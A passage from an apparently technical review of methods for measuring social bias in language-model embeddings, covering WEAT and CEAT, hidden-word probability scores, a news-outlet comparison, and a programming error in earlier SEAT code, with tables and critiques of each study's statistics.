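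This design avoids comparing a whole word with a split one because the measured word is always *person*. It gives a positive effect for *cisgender* over *transgender* and for *heterosexual* over *homosexual* in all five models. The models disagree on other pairs. The effect size for *young* over *old* was 0.50 in GPT-Neo and −0.68 in ALBERT, and for *male* over *female* it was 0.27 in ALBERT and −0.93 in T5.

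Word frequency is still a problem. The researchers tried to balance each pair, but *cisgender* is only about a twentieth as common as *transgender* in English books, and that pair has the largest average effect (0.60). The p-values, many below 10⁻³⁰, don't address this, because the researchers calculated them as if the 2,048 phrases were separate observations, although every comparison depends on a single pair of words. The researchers also admit that the phrases are hardly natural input, because people rarely describe anyone with twelve adjectives in a row.

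A June 2026 study, *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, applied the same approach to newer models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. It first compared ways of handling split words, by correlating projections with human ratings of pleasantness:

| Model | First piece | Largest values | Average | Last piece |
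| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The last piece performed best in every model, as it did in GPT-2. These correlations come from the same easy set of ratings that Wolfe and Caliskan used, so they probably overstate how well projection works on ordinary vocabulary. The correlation of 0.71 that Sun and colleagues found for a much larger word list may be more typical.

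The main experiment tested whether asking a model to reconsider reduces bias. The researchers gave each model a phrase with twelve descriptions and asked whether the phrase fit common expectations, contradicted them or couldn't be evaluated. They then asked the model to review its answer and measured the projection of *person* before and after the review.

The variance of the projections across all the phrases fell by 73% to 88% on average, depending on the model. A 77% drop in variance roughly halves the standard deviation. The second round reduced the variance by 55% to 82% even without explicit guidance to avoid bias, so much of the drop may come from the extra conversation before the phrase. That conversation could make *person* less sensitive to the descriptions for reasons unrelated to bias.

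The results are weaker for standardised effect sizes. Across the four models, their absolute values fell in only 53% (Llama-3.1) to 70% (Qwen2.5) of cases, and some social categories showed more bias after reflection. If every projection shrinks by the same factor, the variance falls but the effect size stays the same. Projection avoids much of the trouble with dominant dimensions, but a smaller raw spread still doesn't establish that a model has become less biased.

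## Did the repaired vectors recover expected biases in news articles?

Context averaging didn't recover the expected biases in news articles. Spliethöver and colleagues expected articles from conservative outlets to contain more social bias than those from liberal outlets, but the averaged vectors produced almost the same WEAT scores for both groups. The averaged vectors still matched human judgements of word similarity much better than isolated-word vectors did.

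### The articles and the expected result

Nobody knows the true amount of bias in a text collection, so it is hard to check whether a bias score is accurate. Spliethöver and colleagues looked for texts where they could at least predict which would be more biased. They collected 520,798 articles from 47 US news outlets, covering 2010 to 2021, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They grouped the outlets using political ratings from the news aggregator AllSides.

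| Group | Outlets | Articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | 19 | 285,398 |
| Neutral | 10 | 89,675 |
| Conservative | 18 | 145,725 |

The predictions came from psychology. One cited study found that conservatives reported more prejudice towards groups that challenge traditional values, and another found that liberals placed more value on social equality. If outlets resemble their readers, conservative articles should associate men with careers, and European-American names and Christianity with pleasant words, more strongly than liberal articles do. Neutral outlets should fall in between.

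Psychology can't predict an exact WEAT score, so the researchers used the difference between two scores:

Δ = effect size for conservative articles − effect size for liberal articles

Δ can range from −4 to 4, and Spliethöver and colleagues treated a method as more accurate the closer its Δ was to 4. This is a weak criterion because the psychology studies predict only the direction of the difference. If the real difference were 0.05, a method that gave 0.04 would be more accurate than one that gave 0.4 but would rank lower.

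### Four ways of getting the vectors

For each group of outlets, the researchers made four sets of word vectors:

- **word2vec**, trained from scratch on the group's articles.
- **Frequency-agnostic embeddings**, also trained from scratch. While one neural network learns to predict text, a second one tries to tell from a word's vector whether the word is common or rare. The first is trained to make that difficult, which should reduce the effect of frequency on the vectors.
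- **Fine-tuned BERT**, which the researchers trained further on the group's articles for four passes and then fed isolated words.
- **Context-averaged BERT**, in which they left BERT unchanged, fed it the group's sentences containing each word, and averaged the results.

The two BERT methods differ in both model and input. The fine-tuned version trains the model on news and gives it isolated words, while the averaged version gives news text to the unmodified model. Comparing them therefore can't show how much difference the isolated words made, and the researchers didn't try averaging with a fine-tuned model. They did test plain BERT with isolated words, which differs from the averaged version only in its input.

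### Word similarity

The researchers first ran two word-similarity tests, WordSim-353 and MEN.

| Vectors | WordSim-353: liberal | Neutral | Conservative | MEN: liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, isolated words | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
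| BERT, context-averaged | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Plain BERT with isolated words scored 0.25 on WordSim-353 and 0.21 on MEN. Changing only the input, from isolated words to news sentences, raised the scores to between 0.62 and 0.77. Results were similar for word pairs that included one of the 100 rarest words in the articles.

The word2vec scores are close to zero, so those vectors contain almost no usable information about similarity. A mistake in training or in looking up the words seems at least as likely a cause as the one Spliethöver and colleagues suggest, which is that there were too few articles to train on. A shortage of articles can't be the main reason, because the frequency-agnostic embeddings were trained on the same articles and did far better. The liberal group also had three times as many articles as the neutral one, but its word2vec vectors weren't consistently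 better.

### WEAT scores

The WEAT results don't follow the same pattern. A positive difference means that the conservative articles had the higher score.

| Test | Vectors | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Difference (Δ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | word2vec | −0.151 | −0.169 | 0.230 | 0.381 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.763 | 0.131 |
| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.275 | 0.036 | 0.671 | 0.396 |
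| | Averaged BERT | 0.334 | 0.409 | 0.370 | 0.036 |
| Ethnicity | word2vec | 0.060 | −0.061 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 0.555 | 0.680 | 0.658 | 0.103 |
| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.419 | −0.182 |
| | Averaged BERT | 0.419 | 0.422 | 0.429 | 0.010 |
| Religion | word2vec | 0.301 | −0.002 | −0.298 | −0.600 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 1.166 | 0.795 | 1.181 | 0.015 |
| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.873 | 1.235 | 0.442 | −0.431 |
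| | Averaged BERT | 0.479 | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.040 |

Averaged BERT had the best word vectors but barely separated the two groups of outlets. Fine-tuned BERT separated them by 0.396 in the expected direction on gender, but in the wrong direction on ethnicity and religion.

A large difference isn't evidence of accuracy. For gender, word2vec's Δ of 0.381 is almost as big as the best one, although its vectors failed the similarity tests. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. With 25 words on each side of the test, effect sizes from meaningless vectors would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the difference between two independent effect sizes would have one of 0.40. The largest difference in the table is only one and a half times that, and shorter lists would make chance differences larger. Spliethöver and colleagues don't report significance tests for these differences.

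The three groups appear in the expected order (liberal lowest, conservative highest) in two of the twelve rows, the same number that random scores would produce on average. Both rows are from averaged BERT, with differences of 0.010 and 0.040.

Spliethöver and colleagues conclude that the frequency-agnostic and averaged vectors encode social bias more accurately than word2vec, though not for every type of bias. Both have a positive Δ on all three tests. But by their criterion, word2vec did better than averaged BERT on gender and ethnicity, so their conclusion depends heavily on the religion test.

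The scores differ much more between methods than between outlets. For religion in conservative articles, the score is −0.298 with word2vec and 1.181 with frequency-agnostic embeddings. The researchers therefore advise against interpreting a WEAT score without something to compare it with.

### Two problems in the paper

The first problem is the sign of the scores. Spliethöver and colleagues write that they expect liberal articles to be biased against men, European-American names and Christianity, and that this should give positive scores. They expect the opposite for conservative articles. With these expectations, the ideal Δ would be −4, but they treat 4 as ideal.

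The sentence about liberal articles is probably the mistake, since the researchers also describe lower liberal scores as the expected result when they discuss yearly trends. If the definition of Δ is wrong instead, fine-tuned BERT recovered the expected biases for ethnicity and religion but not for gender. Averaged BERT's results are close to zero either way. Anyone repeating the study should also check the order of the word lists. The paper gives African-American names and pleasant words first, and entering them in that order would make a positive score indicate a bias in favour of African-American names.

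The second problem is the remark that both BERT-based methods have lower WEAT scores than plain BERT, which is only partly true. Plain BERT with isolated words scored 0.098 on gender, 1.234 on ethnicity and 0.621 on religion. The two methods scored lower in all six ethnicity results and four of the six religion results, but higher in five of the six gender results.

Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the news was less biased than BERT's original training text. For the averaged vectors, the change of input could also explain the drop. Switching from isolated words to news sentences lowered the ethnicity score by about 0.81, whereas switching between groups of outlets changed it by at most 0.01. This comparison uses the same model throughout, so it is good evidence that using isolated words can change a bias score substantially, but it doesn't show which score is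 more accurate.

### Did BERT's original training outweigh the news?

One possible reason for the small differences is that BERT's hidden states depend mostly on what it learned before it processed these articles. Its original training text contained about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The averaged version did not train BERT further on the news, so an article could affect a word's vector only through the surrounding sentence.

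Field and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, found evidence of this problem in a different task. They trained a predictor on averaged BERT vectors for words that raters had scored for power, then used it to estimate how powerful people seem in a text. On new words, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings. When they hid the word and used only its context, the correlation fell to 0.64.

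They then turned to news articles about a sexual harassment allegation in the #MeToo movement. These articles often portrayed traditionally powerful men as weak. The task was to say which of two people seemed more powerful, and human annotators labelled 383 pairs to provide the answers.

| Method | Name visible | Name hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained predictor | 41.8% | 49.6% |
| Projection onto a "power" direction | 49.3% | 59.0% |

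Guessing would score 50%, and choosing the person mentioned more often scored 58.0%. Hiding the name helped here, although it had made results worse on ordinary words. Field and Tsvetkov concluded that the vectors were "heavily biased towards their training data". They also report that training the predictor on vectors from newspaper articles instead of film plots made little difference.

Even an explicit statement in the same sentence may not change a word's vector enough. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (*Is She Even Relevant?*, 2026) trained a Dutch BERT on 26 million words from books and found a direction separating male from female words. They put professions into sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" and checked whether the profession's vector fell on the side matching the person's gender. It did so far more reliably when the pairing was stereotypical. Some of this may be specific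 to Dutch, where many general words for professions were historically male forms. But if *woman* often doesn't move *plumber* to the female side, the general slant of a newspaper probably doesn't move it far either.

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it should let the news have more influence. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that further training on left-leaning or right-leaning text generally moved RoBERTa and GPT-2 in the text's political direction. News articles changed RoBERTa's social values by 0.64 points on a political compass, compared with 1.60 for social media posts. However, *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) compared 63 film-review classifiers and found that their gender bias was more likely to come from the public BERT models than from the fine-tuning data.

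An obvious next experiment is to fine-tune BERT on the news sentences before averaging over them. If the outlets then separated in the expected direction, BERT's original training would be a likely explanation for the earlier result.

### Did the word lists miss the bias?

Spliethöver and colleagues also suspect that the articles express stereotypes too indirectly for fixed word lists to detect. They quote a conservative article that urges parents to teach their daughters "biblical womanhood". The excerpt conveys a clear view of women's roles but mentions no job or career, so a test comparing career words with family words could easily miss it.

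Outlets may also use different words for the same group. Liberal articles might use *immigrant* where conservative ones use *alien*, and a word list with only one of these would miss part of the coverage. Names are a further problem because a name in a news article usually refers to a particular person, so its averaged vector may depend more on what a few politicians or athletes did that year than on attitudes towards an ethnic group.

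Word vectors can detect indirect associations in news under the right conditions. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* tested this with GloVe vectors and a collection of 697,913 German news articles. The researchers removed every mention of Italians, then added 347 pairs of sentences that indirectly linked Italians to either admiration or fear. One sentence in a pair might mention an Italian actor and the other an actor's admirable performance. A third version of the collection used sentences chosen to avoid both associations.

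The researchers trained GloVe 100 times on each version because vectors based on so few mentions are unstable. The median scores differed in the expected directions, though there was some overlap between individual runs. They then showed each of 1,937 people 50 of the sentences, and people's impressions largely agreed with the scores. The version people read explained 16% to 21% of the variation in their answers.

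This was a fairly favourable test, since the researchers chose the sentences using an embedding model and removed all competing mentions of the group. It also used GloVe, which learns its vectors entirely from the articles. The same approach would still work well for testing averaged BERT. A researcher could add sentences with a known association to the news articles and measure how many it takes to change the WEAT score.

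### Were the expectations wrong?

The small differences may also be real. The psychology studies measured people's attitudes, and news outlets don't necessarily express their readers' prejudices. Spliethöver and colleagues consider this unlikely, based on the literature and their own reading of sample articles. But their labels are rough, because they applied each outlet's current political rating to all its articles, including those from a decade earlier. They also kept articles on every topic, which could dilute differences that appear mainly in political coverage.

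Other studies find political differences, but on narrower subjects. *Partisan US News Media Representations of Syrian Refugees* (2023) analysed 47,388 articles and found that left-leaning outlets tended to portray refugees as child victims, while right-leaning outlets tended to portray them as Islamic terrorists. *Using word embeddings to probe sentiment associations of politically loaded terms* used 27 million articles to train separate vectors for each of 47 US outlets. Outlets on both sides tended to associate positive words with their own political camp and negative words with the other.

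But differences in coverage don't always follow political lines. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (2023) compared how outlets described pairs such as Afghanistan and the United States, and found that outlets with different AllSides ratings mostly used negative language about the same pairs. So someone could reasonably expect outlets to have opposite slants on refugees or political parties without expecting them to differ much in how often men's names appear near career words.

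BERT's original training is probably the best-supported explanation for the averaged scores, because other experiments show the same resistance to context. But the news study can't rule out the other two explanations, and all three may have contributed.

### Yearly trends

Spliethöver and colleagues also calculated averaged vectors for each group of outlets in each year from 2010 to 2021, leaving out the 107,206 undated articles. Gender bias stayed roughly level or fell slightly, while ethnic and religious bias rose. Liberal articles generally scored lower than conservative ones on gender and religion, but the two groups were similar on ethnicity.

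The BERT model was the same for every year, so these changes must come from the sentences, but they might reflect a shift in topics or outlets rather than attitudes. Lean-left outlets supplied 31% of the dated liberal articles in 2012 but less than 10% in 2018. The share of conservative articles from lean-right outlets fell from 62% in 2012 to 32% in 2016, then rose to 56% in 2021.

Some of the yearly samples are also small, with only 3,100 neutral articles in 2011, and each year has a single score with no margin of error. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) shows one way to add a margin, which is to repeatedly draw random samples from the word lists and recalculate each year's WEAT-based score. This can reveal whether a trend disappears when a few words change, which would make it weak evidence of a change in society.

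### Later studies of averaged vectors

No one seems to have published a replication of the news comparison. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) compared ten ways of extracting word vectors from BERT for WEAT and found that none was consistently best across languages.

A more direct test of averaging comes from *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*. The researchers averaged each word over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences, took the vectors from the last layer, and ran the ten standard WEATs before and after whitening. They also included word2vec, GloVe and two models trained to represent whole sentences, for a total of seven. If uᵢ is a principal component of the vectors and λᵢ is the variance along it, whitening gives:

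whitened v = sum over i of [(v − μ) · uᵢ / √(λᵢ + 0.001)] uᵢ

Unlike all-but-the-top, whitening doesn't require choosing how many components to remove, but it may amplify noise by stretching the directions in which the vectors vary least.

After whitening, 12 of the 70 combinations of model and test lost significance and 10 gained it. BERT lost significance on all three tests of European-American and African-American names. In GPT-2, the score on the test comparing musical instruments with weapons rose from −0.87 to 1.05. The negative score means that, before whitening, the averaged vectors associated pleasant words more with weapons than with instruments.

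That result is a strong reason to check averaged vectors before using them. Whitening also raised GPT-2's score on WordSim-353, a test unrelated to bias, from 0.263 to 0.620. It raised BERT's score on the same test from 0.560 to 0.658, but lowered its score on a test of sentence similarity from 0.633 to 0.578.

Spliethöver and colleagues did not whiten their vectors or run a control test, such as one comparing instruments with weapons. Whitening might change the ethnicity scores of about 0.42, but it wouldn't necessarily separate the outlets. If BERT gives *nurse* nearly the same averaged vector in liberal and conservative articles, the same correction will usually leave the two vectors close together.

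## Do measures that use no single vector per word do better?

If BERT gives *nurse* nearly the same averaged vector in liberal and conservative news, a tester might prefer a measure that doesn't need one vector per word. Researchers have tried three alternatives: keeping many vectors for each word and computing a range of bias scores, using the model's word probabilities instead of vectors, and asking a chat model to pair words with groups. All three avoid isolated words, but none is clearly more accurate than a well-made single vector. They often disagree, and two of them sometimes fail control tests such as comparing flowers with insects.

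### Thousands of scores instead of one

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, introduced the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). It takes its sentences from Reddit comments posted in 2014:

1. Collect sentences containing each word on the WEAT lists, and store the word's hidden state from each one.
2. Pick one stored hidden state at random for every word, and run an ordinary WEAT on them.
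3. Repeat step 2 N times. The main experiments used N = 10,000.
4. Combine the N effect sizes into one weighted mean.

With only five words per list and two sentences per word, there are already 1,048,576 possible combinations, so CEAT has to sample them.

Step 4 uses a random-effects model, a method for combining studies whose true effects may differ. Let ESᵢ be the effect size of draw i, Vᵢ the variance within that draw and Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ. Then:

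combined effect size = [sum of vᵢ × ESᵢ] / [sum of vᵢ], where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

σ² = [Q − (N − 1)] / c, or 0 if Q is less than N − 1

Q = sum of Wᵢ × ESᵢ² − (sum of Wᵢ × ESᵢ)² / (sum of Wᵢ)

c = sum of Wᵢ − (sum of Wᵢ²) / (sum of Wᵢ)

Here σ² estimates how much the effect sizes vary between draws, beyond the variance within them. The standard error of the combined effect size is √(1 / sum of vᵢ). Dividing the combined effect size by its standard error and looking up the result in a normal distribution gives a two-sided p-value.

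Suppose three draws give effect sizes of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, each with a variance of 0.04. Then Q is 8, c is 50 and σ² is 0.12. All three draws get the same weight, so the combined effect size is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.23 and a p-value of about 0.009. With 300 draws, 100 at each of those effect sizes, the combined effect size would still be 0.6, but the standard error would fall to 0.019 and the p-value would be far below 10⁻³⁰.

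That is why nearly all of CEAT's published p-values are tiny, including one below 10⁻⁷ for an effect size of 0.02. They show that the mean over these words and sentences isn't exactly zero, which is a much weaker claim than that the model is biased against a group. Guo and Caliskan report that five results, including effect sizes of −0.01 and 0.01, were significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000.

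The weights also probably make little difference to the result. Guo and Caliskan define Vᵢ as the variance of the target words' associations, whereas a standard random-effects model uses the sampling variance of the effect size. Associations are differences between cosines and usually small, so Vᵢ is probably tiny compared with σ². All the draws then get almost equal weight, and the combined effect size is close to a plain average.

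### What the spread shows

CEAT's main advantage is that the tester can look at all 10,000 effect sizes. Suppose two models both have an average effect size of 0.3, but the first stays between 0.2 and 0.4 in every draw, while the second has 1.2 in half the draws and −0.6 in the other half. The first model's bias is small and always in the same direction, whereas the second's is larger and changes direction depending on the sentences drawn. A single averaged vector per word would hide this difference.

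Guo and Caliskan found that effect sizes varied most in GPT-2, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo. Their example compares Mexican-American women's names with European-American men's names, using words people associate with each group. ELMo had a combined effect size of 1.51, while GPT-2 had −0.32 with a much wider spread.

A wide spread of effect sizes doesn't necessarily mean that a model's bias depends on context. With eight target words in each group, random vectors would give effect sizes that average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Each CEAT draw also combines dozens of unrelated sentences, so no draw corresponds to a situation in which someone would use the model. A tester could shuffle the target words between the two groups, rerun CEAT and compare the resulting spread with the original.

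The combined effect sizes raise similar doubts about GPT-2:

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European-American and African-American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
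| Science and arts, male and female terms | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

Guo and Caliskan conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four models and GPT-2 the least, and suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its context, the weaker its general stereotypes become. It seems more likely that CEAT works badly on GPT-2, because it computes ordinary cosines on last-layer hidden states, and the dominant dimensions distort those cosines. By the same measure, GPT-2 barely associates flowers with pleasantness, and it associates weapons with pleasantness more strongly than it does musical instruments. GPT-2's averaged vectors also gave a negative score on the weapons test until whitening made it positive.

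Using one sentence per word also makes the effect sizes smaller, because differences between sentences increase WEAT's denominator, as they do in SEAT. Taking more draws doesn't correct this, so CEAT scores can't be compared directly with WEAT scores from averaged vectors, even if both use the same text.

The choice of sentences still matters. Guo and Caliskan reran every test with the same set of Reddit sentences for all four models. BERT's career score fell from 0.92 to 0.41, and its score for science and arts rose from −0.07 to 0.17. Effect sizes can't go beyond 2 or −2, so the average of 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of at most 0.02. The difference of 0.51 must therefore come from the sentences or how the researchers processed them. Guo and Caliskan nevertheless describe the variation between the two versions as low.

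The inputs are also not fully natural. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) reports that Guo and Caliskan kept only four words on each side of the word of interest, so BERT received fragments of about nine words. These are much more natural than a single word, but still far shorter than the passages BERT was trained on.

### Probabilities for hidden words

BERT learned by predicting hidden words, so a sentence with a gap is an input it has had a great deal of practice with. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used this to measure bias without extracting any vectors. To find out whether BERT associates *programmer* with men or women, they compare two probabilities for each pronoun:

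1. Give BERT "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of *he* in the gap.
2. Hide *programmer* as well, and record the probability of *he* in the same position. This is the prior, which captures how much BERT favours *he* in any such sentence.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
4. Do the same for *she*, and subtract.

bias score = log[P(*he*) / prior(*he*)] − log[P(*she*) / prior(*she*)]

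Delobelle and colleagues report a probability of 0.615 for *He* in "___ is a doctor." The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose *She* has a probability of 0.20 in that sentence, and the priors are 0.40 for *He* and 0.10 for *She*. The word *doctor* multiplies the probability of *He* by about 1.5 and doubles that of *She*, so the score is 0.43 − 0.69 = −0.26. This negative score indicates that *doctor* leans female, even though BERT gives *He* about three times the probability of *She*.

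The correction is appropriate for isolating what the word *doctor* contributes, but someone who uses BERT to fill in text gets the uncorrected preference. Delobelle and colleagues mention a study that instead treated a Dutch model's general preference for male pronouns as the evidence of bias.

To test a whole word list, Kurita and colleagues compute this score for every attribute word, then divide the difference between the two attribute sets' means by the standard deviation, as in WEAT. The table compares the results with ordinary WEAT on GloVe and on BERT. An asterisk marks significance at the 0.01 level.

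| Test | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, BERT | Probability score, BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European-American and African-American names | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Career and family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Science and arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

Kurita and colleagues conclude that their method is more sensitive than WEAT because it gives significant results on all five tests, while WEAT on BERT gives none. The effect sizes support this less clearly. On the names test, WEAT's effect size is larger than the probability score's but isn't significant. WEAT's significance test shuffles the names, and BERT's vocabulary has only five of the African-American names as whole words. With five names a side, an effect size has to exceed about 1.47 to be significant. The probability method shuffles the 25 pleasant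 and 25 unpleasant words instead, which lowers the threshold to about 0.66.

The methods also use different target words. For the probability scores, Kurita and colleagues replaced the lists of names with *he*, *she*, *boys*, *girls*, *men* and *women*, and the racial names with *black* and *white*, because many of the original words produced ungrammatical sentences and very low probabilities. The three gender tests are puzzling because they have only eight attribute words a side, which gives a threshold of about 1.16, and all three scores are below it. Perhaps the significance test counted each template separately.

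The prior may not be a good baseline. Kurita and colleagues also computed the score for job titles, skills and character traits. The scores leaned male for 88.5% of well-paid jobs and 84.0% of skills, but also for 80.0% of positive traits and 78.9% of negative ones. If nearly any word in the second gap makes *he* relatively more likely, the score partly measures the difference between a filled gap and an empty one. The template also matters. When Seshadri and colleagues ran a similar test on RoBERTa, changing *is* to *was* reversed the result.

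Some evidence links the scores to behaviour. Kurita and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to identify which person a pronoun refers to, using equal numbers of male and female examples. The classifier labelled 13.9% of female pronouns as referring to neither candidate, compared with 11.5% of male pronouns. This happened more in texts on topics with male-leaning probability scores, but the correlation was only 0.21, so most of the variation has other causes.

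### A programming error in earlier scores

Husse and Spitz reran SEAT, Tan and Celis's version of it, CEAT and the probability score on the same eight tests. They used ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and small versions of two newer decoders, OPT and BLOOM (both 2022). Their most important finding is a mistake in the original SEAT code, which passed ELMo each sentence as a string of characters instead of the list of words the software required. As a result, ELMo treated each character as a separate word.

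Correcting this programming error changed ELMo's SEAT scores a great deal. The flowers score rose from 0.42 to 1.18, the racial names score from −0.38 to 0.37, and the career score from −0.38 to 1.38. The ELMo scores from May and colleagues are therefore unreliable, including the apparently opposite racial biases on long and short lists of names. Tan and Celis reused the code, which explains why their ELMo scores matched those of May and colleagues so closely and means that the match is not independent confirmation.

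### Templates or Reddit sentences

Husse and Spitz then changed one choice at a time. The table shows WEAT effect sizes computed from embeddings at the word's own position, first in neutral templates and then in Reddit comments.

| Test | BERT: template | BERT: Reddit | GPT-2: template | GPT-2: Reddit | OPT: template | OPT: Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
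| European-American and African-American names | 0.81 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.74 | −0.21 | 0.45 |
| Career and family | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Occupations | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Templates usually give larger effect sizes in these three models. One reason is that a varied set of comments adds more to the denominator than a handful of nearly empty sentences. For racial names in OPT, however, the sign changes, which extra noise alone wouldn't normally cause. In ELMo, by contrast, Reddit comments give slightly higher scores on all four tests.

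Reddit comments gave a larger number of significant results, which Husse and Spitz take to mean that real text makes subtle biases easier to detect. But they used 1,000 comments per word, far more than the number of templates, and treating each comment as a separate item makes even small effects significant. They also point out that Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American, so the comments add their own biases.

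The words used to represent a group can affect a bias score as much as the sentences around them. In BERT, the racial bias score in templates was 0.81 with first names but −0.45 with terms such as *Nigerian American* and *Irish American*.

### Which position to read

Husse and Spitz also compared CEAT scores computed from the first piece of each word, the last piece, the average of all pieces, and the vector usually taken to represent the whole sentence. That vector comes from the start token in BERT and the last token in GPT-2 and OPT.

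| Test and model | Sentence | First piece | Average | Last piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career and family, BERT | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Flowers and insects, BERT | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Racial names, OPT | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| White men's and Black women's names, BERT | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| White men's and Black women's names, GPT-2 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

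The sentence vectors give the lowest or nearly the lowest score in every row. This fits the idea that they contain too much information about the rest of the sentence. Husse and Spitz recommend using the vector at the word's own position instead.

They also write that the biases they detect don't seem to depend on whether a split word is represented by its first piece, its last piece or the average of its pieces. That holds for the career test, where the common names are all whole words in BERT's vocabulary, but clearly not for the test of white men's and Black women's names, where GPT-2 shows either a very large bias or none depending on the choice. This test includes names like *Lakisha* and *Nichelle* and attribute words like *unfeminine*, which tokenizers tend to split. CEAT doesn't require choosing a sentence for each word, but it still needs a rule for split words, and that rule matters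 most for the groups whose names are rarest.

### Cosine or probability

Husse and Spitz compared the two ways of scoring directly by using BERT and Reddit sentences for both. They drew probability scores repeatedly, as CEAT does with effect sizes. They tried the full word lists, lists reduced to target words in BERT's vocabulary, and Kurita and colleagues' simplified lists.

| Test | Cosine: simplified | Cosine: in vocabulary | Cosine: full | Probability: simplified | Probability: in vocabulary | Probability: full |
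| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Racial groups | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.23 | no score | no score |
| Occupations | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.25 | no score | no score |

The missing scores come from rare words, whose probabilities are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Limiting the lists to BERT's vocabulary removes at least a third of the words from four of the five tests that Husse and Spitz could reduce. It removes every name from the tests of white men and Black women. The probability method therefore doesn't solve the problem of split and rare words.

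The method also does badly on the flowers test. With the full word lists, its effect size is only 0.09, even in templates. The original study reported 0.87, but it used only four words (*flower*, *flowers*, *insect* and *insects*) in place of all 50 targets. Since the method can't detect people's preference for flowers over insects, a null result from it isn't reliable evidence that BERT has no racial bias.

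Husse and Spitz conclude that cosine-based measures are more reliable than probabilities. Delobelle and colleagues, whose survey covers many of the same methods, instead recommend avoiding vector-based measures where possible, because choosing a vector adds another source of disagreement. They name Kurita and colleagues' score as a good alternative. Another alternative is DisCo, which fills a template such as "___ likes to ___" with different names and counts how many of the model's top three continuations differ between genders.

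The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Delobelle and colleagues concentrated on gender and professions, where *he* and *she* are common single tokens and probability scores work. Most of the failures that Husse and Spitz found involved names and longer lists. A probability score is therefore reasonable for pronouns, but not for first names.

### How well the measures agree

If several measures capture the same bias, their scores should rise and fall together. Husse and Spitz checked this across their eight tests. For ELMo, the three cosine-based methods correlated at between 0.79 and 0.86. For BERT, scores from SEAT's sentence vectors correlated at −0.44 with scores from the vectors at the words' own positions. The probability score correlated at 0.23 with the sentence-vector scores, −0.14 with the word-position scores and −0.12 with CEAT. These figures are rough because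 each is based on at most eight tests, and in such a small sample the correlation between two unrelated measures would often be as far from zero as 0.4.

Delobelle and colleagues compared measures across five models, including BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They fine-tuned each model to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women. Tan and Celis's version of WEAT, which uses the word's own position, correlated strongly with this difference. CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and altered sentences written by crowdworkers, correlated with it less strongly.

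That supports using vectors from templates, but five models are too few to settle the question. Delobelle and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the finished application, where a bias would affect people.

### Asking a chat model to pair words

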